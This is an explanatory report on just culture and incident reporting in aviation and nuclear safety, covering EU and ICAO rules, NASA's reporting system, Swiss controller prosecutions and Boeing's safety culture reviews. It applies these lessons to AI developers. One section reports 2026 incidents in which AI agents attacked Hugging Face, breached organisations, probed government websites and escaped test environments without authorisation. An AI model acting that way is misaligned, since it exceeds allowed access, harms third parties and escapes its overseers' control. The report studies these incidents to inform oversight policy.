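Article 16(10) removes these protections for wilful misconduct. It also removes them for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional care, that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary slip falls well short of this. Under the regulation's preamble, people who deliberately fail to report when they have a duty to should also lose their protection.

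But the ban on state proceedings applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". If a country's criminal code punishes ordinary negligence, its prosecutors can bring charges. Countries may extend the protection to criminal cases, but do not have to. Victims can still sue for damages.

The European Commission's report *on the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) found that people reported more, with the EU's central database receiving just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. But eleven member states had failed to designate a body responsible for just culture, and the Commission opened legal proceedings against them. In small organisations, colleagues could often work out who had filed a report even without a name on it. Some states said that collecting and processing so many reports left them little time to analyse them. The European Commission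 (2021) added that most member states still needed formal arrangements between their aviation and judicial authorities.

The effect on accidents is less clear. The accident rate fell from 3.5 per million flights before the regulation took effect to 1.3 afterwards, but it had already been falling since 2014. The Commission concluded only that the regulation had "likely made a certain contribution". Reports could also have increased because there were more mistakes or more flights, although a 45% rise in four years is hard to explain without more willingness to report.

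### The international version

ICAO addresses the same issue in two annexes to its 1944 convention. Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and investigators should not apportion blame. A state may release witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely damage to that investigation and future ones.

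Annex 19, on safety management, which first applied in 2013, gives similar protection to the data that reporting systems collect. States must protect data from voluntary systems, and ICAO recommends that they also protect data from mandatory ones. The annex allows exceptions when the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity under national law, or when a court's need for the data outweighs the harm to safety reporting.

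Both annexes let national authorities weigh safety against justice, and states can notify ICAO that they depart from a standard. The international rules therefore call for careful consideration before a judge uses a controller's statement, but do not prohibit its use.

### Who decides that a mistake was honest

The British psychologist James Reason gave the idea much of its theory in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He described a good safety culture as having five components:

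- An informed culture, in which managers know the real state of the people and equipment they are responsible for.
- A reporting culture, in which people are willing to report their own errors and near misses.
- A just culture, in which they know where the line lies between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.
- A flexible culture, in which authority can pass to the people with the right expertise when conditions change.
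- A learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and acts on them.

Managers cannot be informed without reports, and people will not report if they expect unfair punishment. James Reason still thought reckless people should be punished, because their colleagues would find it just as unfair if they escaped.

Reason proposed locating the line by asking in turn whether the person intended the harm, had been drinking or taking drugs, or knowingly broke a procedure that was workable and correct. If the answers are no, the assessor applies the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The assessor considers whether someone with similar training and experience would have acted differently in the same situation. If probably not, blaming the individual is pointless, since the next person in the job would make the same mistake. If a typical colleague would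 have done better, the assessor still checks for gaps in training or selection before calling the act negligent.

The test is only as reliable as the assessor's understanding of the situation. An assessor who knows that two aircraft nearly collided will find it hard to imagine a controller who did not foresee it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes this as hindsight bias, which draws attention to what the operator did wrong instead of what made sense at the time. The test also excuses any bad habit that everybody shares. For example, a replacement engineer at NASA before the Challenger accident might well have accepted the damaged seals too.

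Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that "gross negligence" is a judgment people make about an act, so who draws the line matters more than where it is. A panel of controllers and a public prosecutor can reach opposite conclusions about the same radio exchange, but only the prosecutor can bring a case that sends the controller to prison. Dekker also suggested that, after an accident, people start by asking who was hurt and what they need.

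Under the EU regulation, the employer first decides which mistakes to punish, using its own rules, and the state's designated body can object. A criminal court may then decide differently. Two schemes in the United States give a clearer answer to Dekker's question of who decides.

### Why pilots confess to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

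The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over anyone's licence, to run the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

When a pilot, controller or mechanic reports a safety problem to NASA, NASA returns a time-stamped strip from the form as proof of filing. It removes identifying details from the report before adding it to a public database. The FAA's rules bar it from using these reports for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime.

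If the FAA finds out about the violation some other way, the reporter can produce the strip. The agency still records a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
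- The person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

These conditions settle much of Dekker's question in advance, because a pilot can check three of them without guessing what an official will think. The protection is also modest, since a careless pilot who files a report every week can still use only one waiver in five years.

NASA has received roughly two million reports since 1976 and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports can show that a particular runway or chart keeps confusing people, but not how often a given mistake happens, because reporting is voluntary and some pilots file mainly for the protection.

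Someone still has to act on safety records. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. American accident investigators later reported that helicopters and airliners there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The data existed before the collision, but the FAA had not used it to move the helicopter route.

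### The three-party committee

Under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program, which dates from the 1990s, an airline, the FAA and usually a union sign an agreement that covers one group of the airline's employees, such as pilots or mechanics. An event review committee with one member from each party tries to decide unanimously whether to accept each report employees submit and what to do about it.

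If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee's certificate, and the airline agrees not to use the report to discipline them. The employee may have to complete extra training. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. Employees normally have to report soon after an event, but the committee can accept a late report if nobody would otherwise have known about the event.

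Unlike NASA, the committee can ask the reporter questions and get the airline to fix something. But this requires three parties with different interests to trust each other. In 2008 the programme for pilots at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the union could not agree on protection from discipline. Employees lost a safe way to report, though they had done nothing to cause the lapse.

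The committee that judges a mistake consists of a peer, an employer and a regulator, all of whom know the work. In Switzerland, prosecutors have brought criminal charges against air traffic controllers over mistakes, leaving the judgment to the courts.

### The Swiss controllers

On 15 March 2011 an air traffic controller at Zurich airport cleared two aircraft to take off on crossing runways. One crew noticed and stopped. Swiss authorities prosecuted the controller, although, according to ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*, he had reported the incident voluntarily and it had caused no injury or damage.

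The controller, Fabian Hummel, and a colleague write in *Just Culture in Switzerland* (Hummel and Baumgartner, 2023) that the prosecutor used the published accident investigation report to charge him in 2014. A district court acquitted him in April 2016 and recommended that the airport and the air traffic control company make systemic changes. The prosecution appealed, and in December 2018 a higher court in Zurich convicted him of negligence. The Federal Supreme Court accepted his appeal in October 2019. The prosecutor could not appeal again, according to *Swiss Controller Acquitted*, by the international controllers' federation, IFATCA.

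Hummel returned to the tower for training in 2021, ten years after the incident. By then, the airport and Skyguide, the company that runs Swiss air traffic control, had made 21 changes, including better warning systems, lower arrival rates at busy times and a second controller in heavy traffic. These changes suggest that another controller in Hummel's place that day could easily have made the same mistake.

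Hummel's was one of three such cases:

| Near miss | Lower courts | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich airport, 15 March 2011: two airliners on crossing runways | Acquitted in 2016, convicted on appeal in 2018 | Acquitted by the Federal Supreme Court, October 2019 |
| Zurich airport, 22 August 2012: an airliner and a light aircraft on a training flight | Convicted by the district court | Acquitted by the Superior Court of Zurich, February 2021 |
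| Swiss airspace, 12 April 2013: a Ryanair Boeing and a TAP Airbus | Convicted by the Federal Criminal Court, May 2018 | Conviction upheld by the Federal Supreme Court, June 2019 |

The 2013 conviction was the first of a Swiss controller to take legal effect, according to AIN's *ATC Reps Warn of Safety Fallout from Swiss Court Ruling* (2019). VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes the incident behind it. A Ryanair pilot asked to climb without giving a call sign. The controller did not ask who was speaking, and cleared a different Ryanair aircraft to climb. The first pilot then climbed towards the TAP aircraft without clearance. Ground warning systems triggered an instruction to turn away, and both crews obeyed. The aircraft came within 1.5 kilometres horizontally and 198 metres vertically; the rules required 9.26 kilometres or 305 metres.

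The controller received a suspended penalty of 18,000 francs. Prosecutors had already punished the Ryanair pilot. The defence argued that the two flight paths would not have crossed and that modern aircraft have warning systems that catch human errors. The court held that controllers have to anticipate other people's mistakes, and that the large breach of the minimum distances clearly indicated concrete danger.

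Under the EU regulation's exceptions, the controller's failure to ask for a call sign would hardly count as a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk. But Article 237 of the Swiss Criminal Code also punishes people who endanger public traffic through ordinary negligence, so the court did not need to decide whether his negligence was gross. The EU rule would probably not have protected him even if it had applied in 2013, because it does not affect national criminal law.

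By Hummel's own account, his final acquittal rested mainly on how much danger the two aircraft had been in, not on the courts accepting just culture. On that basis, two controllers could make equally understandable mistakes and receive different verdicts, depending on how far apart the aircraft were. Reason's test is based on what the controller knew and did, so both would get the same result.

Prosecutors can reasonably argue that controllers should not be exempt, since the same article covers roads, and a lorry driver who endangers people through ordinary carelessness cannot escape it by filing a report. Controllers are also responsible for many more lives. But a controller's report may be the only way to learn of a hazard, while a lorry driver's confession is rarely the only way to find out that a junction is dangerous. VISCHER also raised the concern that people who speak openly to safety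 investigators may be supplying evidence against themselves.

A later change has made that problem worse. FFAC (2025), a Swiss aviation law site, reports that the government deleted the rule requiring investigators to tell witnesses that they have a right to refuse to answer. The official explanation was that this right conflicts with just culture. FFAC doubted whether an ordinance can create a duty to testify. If one can, controllers will have to speak to investigators before Parliament has protected them from prosecutors.

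The Swiss parliament has been working on protection for safety reporting. In a slide presentation, BAZL, the Swiss aviation office, says poor protection leads to too few reports with too little detail, and proposes waiving prosecution in some cases. A draft from the Swiss Federal Administration would let authorities use reports when deciding whether to waive prosecution, and for safety measures that do not target individuals. According to bluewin's *Airports and airlines should be able to use facial recognition*, the government's bill would also hand criminal investigations of aviation accidents and serious incidents to the federal attorney general. According to finanzen.ch's *Ausländische Fluggesellschaften sollen Strecke Genf-Lugano bedienen* (2026), the upper house passed its version by 37 votes to 4 in September 2026 and returned it to the lower house.

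Swiss courts had also held managers responsible. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, while Skyguide was controlling them, and 71 people died. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) reports that a court convicted three Skyguide managers of negligent manslaughter because they had left a single controller in charge. Just culture does not rule out such a verdict, since under it courts should look beyond the controller's actions, and they sometimes find a manager responsible.

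### When AI models reached outside systems

In 2026 several AI models accessed, or tried to access, computer systems without their developers' authorisation. The largest known case was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's own agents, models that act with little supervision, which were being tested for hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

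Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers a similar failure at Anthropic, which had set up tests incorrectly. Reuters mentions a fourth Anthropic case in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported two other OpenAI cases in September 2026.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When it became public | Who disclosed it |
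|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth hacking incident at Anthropic | By early September | By early September | By 11 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |
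| An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | OpenAI |

Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The Anthropic breaches began in April, more than three months before the announcement. The September case at OpenAI became public within five days, which is quick.

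The public dates are weak evidence of when the companies told governments. Aviation reports are confidential, and an AI developer may likewise have told an authority privately weeks before it told the press. The fairest comparison is therefore with the legal deadlines.

### The deadlines compared

The EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own deadlines.

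| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | Events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so | 72 hours for the individual, then 72 hours for the employer |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
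| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI deadlines are not much longer than aviation's, and the Code's deadline for a disrupted power grid is shorter. If the Code's five-day limit had applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it, while an airline in the same position would have had until 26 July at the latest. The Code also asks for updates until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that.

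The larger difference is in which incidents must be reported. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident killed nobody, and the damage was far below the law's billion-dollar threshold for a catastrophe. Unless the agents' behaviour met the deception test, OpenAI may have had no duty to report it to California. European law might have required a report, but lawyers could dispute whether a model in internal testing was on the EU market.

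Neither set of rules requires a company to report ordinary near misses. The Code mentions near-miss data only as possible background to a serious incident. If an agent tried to leave its test environment and failed because an engineer happened to be watching, the developer would not have to report it. That event resembles the aborted take-off at Zurich, which the controller would have to report under today's aviation rules.

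*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed closing this gap before most of these incidents happened. Under its scheme, developers would tell governments, other developers and independent experts about near misses as well as actual harms. The paper noted that existing public databases recorded only tangible harms from AI systems already in use. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to report without offering them leniency, but it works only if a company values its rivals' reports more than it fears revealing its own failures.

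### Who would get the immunity?

People who know about a mistake may suffer for admitting it. Just culture solves this problem in aviation, and AI developers have it too. An engineer who left a test environment connected to the internet, for example, may be the first to realise why an agent escaped it. Aviation's solution relies on a penalty that someone can credibly agree to waive, colleagues who can say what a competent person would have done, and someone to receive reports who will not use them for punishment.

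AI engineers are not licensed, so a regulator has no licence to return to them, but their employer can take away their jobs and shares. The part of the EU regulation that binds employers would therefore transfer to AI developers without a licensing system. A developer could adopt written just culture rules, agree them with staff and ask an outsider to hear complaints. SB 53 protects some staff who report dangers, but it does not stop a company from dismissing them for an error they have admitted.

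Competent practice is harder to define in AI development. Air traffic controllers train to a common standard and have debated details such as call signs for decades, while AI developers have no comparable standard for isolating a dangerous test. Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests, so under the substitution test, a typical engineer at either company might have made the same mistake. It would be fair to excuse the engineer for that reason, but it is a poor excuse for the industry. Now that the failures are public, companies will also find it much harder to claim that they could not have known.

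It also matters who receives the reports. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them, the same arrangement that made American pilots wary in 1975. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general brings any case. This is closer to the NASA model, but California's law doesn't bar the attorney general from using the reports, unlike NASA's arrangement, which bars the FAA from using them.

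Most of the violations a regulator could forgive are the company's rather than an individual employee's. The EU can fine AI developers, and Reuters reported in September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading American ones. A company's lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible while such a case is open. If a prompt, complete report reduced the penalty, they might advise it to report instead. Under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, an airline can already avoid a fine if it reports its own violation, stops it at once and fixes the cause.

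A company may deserve this leniency less than a pilot does. A pilot who mishears an altitude gains nothing from the mistake and may die from it. A developer that tests agents without enough safeguards saves time and money, while the damage falls on another company, such as Hugging Face. If reporting a mistake always cancels the fine, a developer can factor that in and has more reason to be careless under production pressure. The industry is also too small to keep reporters anonymous. Readers could identify a "leading developer" whose agents attacked a model-hosting site even if the report left out its name.

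The Southwest Airlines case shows how offering companies conditional immunity for disclosing violations can fail when the regulator doesn't enforce the conditions. In March 2007 the airline disclosed to the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, and then kept flying them. The disclosure programme required it to stop, but an FAA supervisor let the flights continue. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 the airline agreed to pay $7.5 million.

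A defensible version of just culture for AI developers would copy the limits that aviation places on individuals and add some for companies. The regulator would reduce a penalty only for an unintended failure that it learned of from a prompt report, and only once in several years. The company would have to stop the activity until it had fixed the cause. Victims could still sue, as they can under the EU regulation, and the regulator would keep its power to withdraw the model. OpenAI's July attack might have qualified for a reduction, but its September incidents would have been less likely to qualify.

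## How a safety culture is assessed, and whether assessments work

A company can write just culture rules and open a reporting channel within a few months, but finding out whether its staff trust them is harder. The usual method is a culture assessment, in which assessors judge the organisation's safety culture from surveys, interviews, observation and records. Nuclear companies and regulators have used such assessments for over twenty years. Boeing underwent one, ordered by Congress, after two of its airliners crashed.

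### What assessors do

Assessors often start with a survey, because it is the only cheap way to hear from everybody. Staff rate their agreement with statements about their managers, their colleagues and their own willingness to speak up. Assessors use the scores to decide where to look next. If the night shift in maintenance scores far below the day shift, they talk to the night shift. They also sit in on planning meetings and shift handovers, and read records such as repair backlogs, overtime sheets and the minutes of decisions to postpone work.

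| Method | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Comparing departments, sites and years | People give the answer that seems safe, and many do not reply |
| Interviews and focus groups | Explaining a low score, with examples | Managers may choose or coach the interviewees |
| Observation | Seeing what happens when somebody raises a doubt | People behave better while a stranger watches |
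| Records | Checking what the company did about past warnings | They contain only what somebody chose to write down |

Each method has different weaknesses, so assessors use one to check another. Suppose a plant's engineers say in both the survey and interviews that they can stop any job, but the records show that nobody has stopped one for three years. Perhaps no job needed stopping, or perhaps the engineers have never tested that right. An assessor who had read only the survey would not know to ask which.

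Outside assessors are useful because staff speak more freely to someone who does not set their pay, and because outsiders notice habits that insiders have stopped seeing, such as NASA's tolerance of damaged seals. But they may not understand the work, and a company that chooses and pays its assessors can choose lenient ones.

### The nuclear versions

American nuclear plants mostly assess themselves. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, a panel of managers at each site regularly reviews inspection findings, condition reports and employee concerns. About every two years, the site runs a fuller assessment, usually with help from people at other companies. The panel has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one verdict. In a doctoral dissertation, *Safety Culture Monitoring*, Warren (2015) proposed doing this with multiple-criteria decision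 analysis, a family of techniques that score each factor and weight it by importance. The weights make the panel's reasoning visible, but the managers still have to choose them.

The NRC carries out its own full assessment only when a plant is in serious trouble. When a plant is in the fourth column of the Action Matrix, the last before the agency judges performance unacceptable, the NRC expects the company to have a third party assess its safety culture. NRC specialists then check that work and hold their own interviews and focus groups.

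The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered the fourth column in 2015, and about twenty inspectors arrived late the following year. The NRC accidentally sent the lead inspector's interim notes to a local campaigner. He had written that the staff seemed overwhelmed just trying to run the plant, and that talking would probably not fix its culture problem. The agency's published conclusions were milder. Published assessments go through several rounds of editing, and readers outside the agency rarely learn how blunt the assessors were beforehand. Pilgrim left the fourth column in early 2019, a few months before its owner closed it permanently.

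The IAEA assesses plants at their governments' request, and no plant is required to invite a review. Its Operational Safety Review Teams, made up largely of experts from other countries, spend about three weeks at a plant, and the host can ask for an independent culture assessment as part of the visit. The culture specialists first describe how staff see their own organisation, then compare that description with IAEA standards. This order makes it harder for them to find only what they expected. A team normally returns about 18 months later to check progress.

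### Delegated certification at Boeing

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The FAA relied on Boeing's own employees to certify the MAX, a kind of delegation Congress has allowed since the 1920s because the government has never had enough experts to check every part of every aircraft. Since 2005 the FAA has been able to grant a whole company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The company then sets up a unit of employees who approve designs, witness tests and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. Unit members legally represent the FAA while doing this work and must act independently of the company, which still pays their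 salaries. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members.

A unit member who refuses to approve an aircraft may delay a delivery that their colleagues need. Boeing had evidence that this caused problems. In a 2016 survey of employees in these roles, 39% perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, cites these figures in an appendix on aviation and adds that Boeing came to certify 96% of the MAX's parts itself.

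The survey worked as a measurement, since it detected the pressure about two years before the first crash, but Boeing did not remove the pressure in time.

### The panel that Congress ordered

In 2020 Congress required an expert panel to review the safety culture of companies with delegated authority over large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA chose the members, who included NASA specialists, FAA employees and academics. One was Javier de Luis, an MIT aeronautics lecturer whose sister had died in one of the crashes. They worked from March 2023 to February 2024, and the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* sets out their method:

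- **Documents:** more than 4,000 pages from Boeing, including over 100 policies and procedures.
- **Surveys:** seven that Boeing and two of its unions, for machinists and engineers, had already run. The panel did not write its own.
- **Interviews:** more than 250, each lasting at least an hour, with people ranging from line workers to a member of Boeing's board, at six company locations or online. The total includes FAA employees.

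Panel members signed non-disclosure agreements, so they could not publish anything that Boeing marked as proprietary. Boeing arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said its lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them less candid. NRC inspectors avoid part of this problem by picking their own interviewees.

The panel judged Boeing against James Reason's five components of a safety culture, which Boeing had adopted as its own model. It reached 27 findings and made 53 recommendations, most of them for Boeing and some for the FAA.

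The FAA expert panel's main conclusion was that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company were disconnected on safety culture. Executives spoke of a "safety journey" that had begun after the crashes, but many employees did not know what the programme was for. In *Hearing on FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (Cantwell, 2024), a transcript from the senator who chaired the session, de Luis said that workers looked blank when interviewers asked which safety measure they were working towards, though they knew their production targets. Tracy Dillinger of NASA said that in one survey 95% of respondents did not know who Boeing's chief of safety was, a post the company had created in 2021.

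The panel also doubted Boeing's promise not to retaliate against staff who spoke up. The company's preferred reporting channel, Speak Up, was supposed to protect identities, but employees distrusted it and preferred to tell their manager. Managers did not consistently enter these reports into the safety management system, and people who reported a problem did not always learn the outcome. Managers who decided pay, promotion and discipline could also end up investigating reports from their own part of the company.

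Boeing had moved the ODA unit out of the design engineers' chain of command, which the panel thought had reduced opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate against unit members through salary decisions and furlough rankings, and some engineers in the unit in practice still reported to their old supervisors. When the panel asked Boeing for measures of whether the changes were working, it received none.

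Company documents showed that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022. They also showed that in August 2023, while the panel was at work, Boeing changed a line in its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation".

The strongest case for combining methods comes from the panel's findings on Boeing's safety management system. The FAA had accepted the system in 2020, and the panel agreed that its procedures reflected international and FAA standards. An auditor who reviewed only the documents would have passed Boeing, but the interviews showed that many employees did not understand their role in the system or expect the system to last.

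FAA employees also reported problems at their own agency, describing cases in which managers had overruled their oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting the team.

The report refers to "many employees" and "some interviewees" but seldom gives counts, and it does not compare Boeing with other manufacturers. The panel acknowledged that its methods were mainly qualitative and advised Boeing to run regular assessments with outside professionals. Without numbers from the first assessment, nobody can measure how much Boeing has changed since.

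### Boeing since the panel

On 5 January 2024, while the independent panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Four bolts that should have held it were missing. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX jets a month, a cap that lasted until October 2025. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and found the FAA's oversight ineffective. In 2025 it recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture.

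Investigators also found direct evidence of the pressure that unit members had described to the panel. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that the FAA identified hundreds of quality violations between September 2023 and February 2024 at Boeing's Renton factory and the Wichita plant that made its fuselages. In one case, a Boeing employee from outside the ODA unit pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had already decided the aircraft did not meet the standards. This happened during the panel's review.

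Boeing paid $3.1 million, the most the law allowed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose subcommittee had investigated the company, said Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business.

In April 2024 the FAA also extended to manufacturers the requirement to have a safety management system, which had applied to airlines since 2015. Companies that hold both design and production approvals must have one in place by May 2027, including a confidential reporting system and a code of ethics stating that safety is the organisation's highest priority. Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected only small benefits from a formal system, but promised to adopt one in a 2015 settlement. The rule makes this a legal duty. Employees may still not believe the code of ethics, and the panel had warned that a regulator would struggle to enforce such a statement in daily work.

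In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. According to *Boeing поплатился за сотни нарушений и слабый контроль качества* (2026), the agency cited better production standards. The FAA can measure production standards by counting defects on the factory floor, but finding out whether unit members still feel pressure requires asking them. The FAA does not appear to have published a second round of interviews.

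In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of the regulator itself, examining how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). In an earlier audit of the FAA inspectors who monitor United Airlines' maintenance, the auditors found too few inspectors and high turnover, and recommended an independent survey of the inspectors' workloads and office culture (The Independent, *US audit finds gaps in the FAA's oversight of United Airlines maintenance*).

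### Do higher scores go with safer plants?

Investigators often count a poor safety culture among the causes of an accident, as the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) did. To find out whether anyone could have measured the problem beforehand, researchers need safety culture scores from many plants and a record of what happened at each.

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, came closest to testing whether assessments work. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for the industry body INPO. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen workers at each American nuclear site to take an online survey, and they received 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, 97% of those operating. They kept 60 of the survey's statements, each rated on a seven-point scale. They then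 compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance for 2010 and again for 2011, including unplanned shutdowns, allegations to the NRC, inspection findings, the plant's column in the Action Matrix, human errors and injuries.

Plants with higher survey scores tended to perform better. The statistically significant correlations between the overall score and measures of plant performance ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship, and here a negative figure means that higher scores went with fewer problems. Squaring these figures shows that the score is associated with roughly 7% to 20% of the differences between plants. For unplanned shutdowns, the correlation was −0.37 in the year of the survey and −0.27 the year after.

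The evidence for prediction is mixed. Morrow and colleagues describe the relationships as weaker and less consistent a year later. The overall score hardly shows this, since it correlated significantly with six of the eleven measures in 2010 and seven in 2011. The drop is clearer when the score's nine components are analysed together. For most measures, the components explained a fair amount in 2010 but little that could be distinguished from chance in 2011. The main exceptions were allegations and water chemistry.

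The study acknowledges that it cannot show whether culture caused the better performance. Workers surveyed in July 2010 knew about any emergency shutdowns at their plant earlier that year, and may have rated its culture lower because of them. The 2011 figures reduce this problem but do not remove it, because a plant with trouble one year often has trouble the next, and the analysis did not adjust for earlier performance. A wealthy owner might also buy both better training and better equipment, which could make staff happier and reduce shutdowns even if neither result caused the other.

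Injuries at work had no significant correlation with the overall safety culture score in either year, so a plant's record of cuts and falls is a poor guide to its nuclear safety culture. The component on personal responsibility was almost useless, because nearly everyone agreed strongly that raising concerns was their job. People are harder on their managers than on themselves, so assessors learn more from questions about the organisation.

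Earlier research, which Morrow and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Reviews that pooled many studies found correlations of about −0.22 to −0.39 between survey scores and accidents or injuries. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees reported their own behaviour, and those who rate their company generously may rate themselves generously too. Studies that followed organisations over time had mixed results. One of these studies, which covered 13 offshore oil and gas installations, was too small to reach statistical significance.

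These studies partly answer the objection that "poor safety culture" is just a name for whatever preceded an accident. The scores came from workers rather than accident investigators, and some preceded the problems they were correlated with. But those problems were shutdowns and inspection findings, since no American reactor melted down in 2010 or 2011, and nobody knows how well a survey would predict a disaster. There is also no agreed score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. A regulator could justify visiting a plant because of a low score, but would find it hard to justify closing one.

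There is much less evidence on whether assessments make plants safer. A literature review for the NRC on evaluating attempts to improve safety culture called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain it. All American plants assess themselves, so there is no comparison group. At Davis-Besse, the assessments came with a new reactor head and years of extra inspections, so their effect is hard to isolate.

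### Gaming and survey fatigue

Scores become less informative once people have a stake in them. If a plant manager's bonus rises with the survey result, supervisors will soon urge their teams to answer positively. Companies also tend to measure what is easy to count. Boeing tracked how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

People get tired of surveys, especially when nothing changed after the last one. Of the people Morrow and colleagues invited, 48% responded, and one site asked to be left out because it was busy with another survey. Employees who have given up on the company may be the least likely to reply, which would make the average score too favorable. A sensible assessor therefore publishes the response rate next to the score and treats a sharp fall in one department's response rate as a finding.

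Assessors can guard against misleading answers by asking about specific events instead of opinions ("When did someone last stop a test, and what happened to them?") and comparing the answers with records. Companies can report the results back quickly and tie bonuses to fixing the problems a survey uncovers, so managers have less reason to want a flattering score.

### Assessing an AI developer

A culture assessment would address the same problem at an AI developer as at Boeing, where safety looked better on paper than it was in practice. It relies on assessors who can talk freely with staff, staff who trust them, and someone with the power to act on the findings.

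The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is among the most detailed plans for outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, each with deeper access and more reliable conclusions than the one below it.

| Level | Access to staff | Culture | Rough cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
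| 1 | Key staff, about structure and reporting lines | No separate assessment | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2 | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how decisions happen in practice | No separate assessment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | All relevant staff, plus internal messages about safety | An assessment across the company's functions | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
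| 4 | Interviews at short notice by several independent teams | Builds on level 3 | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

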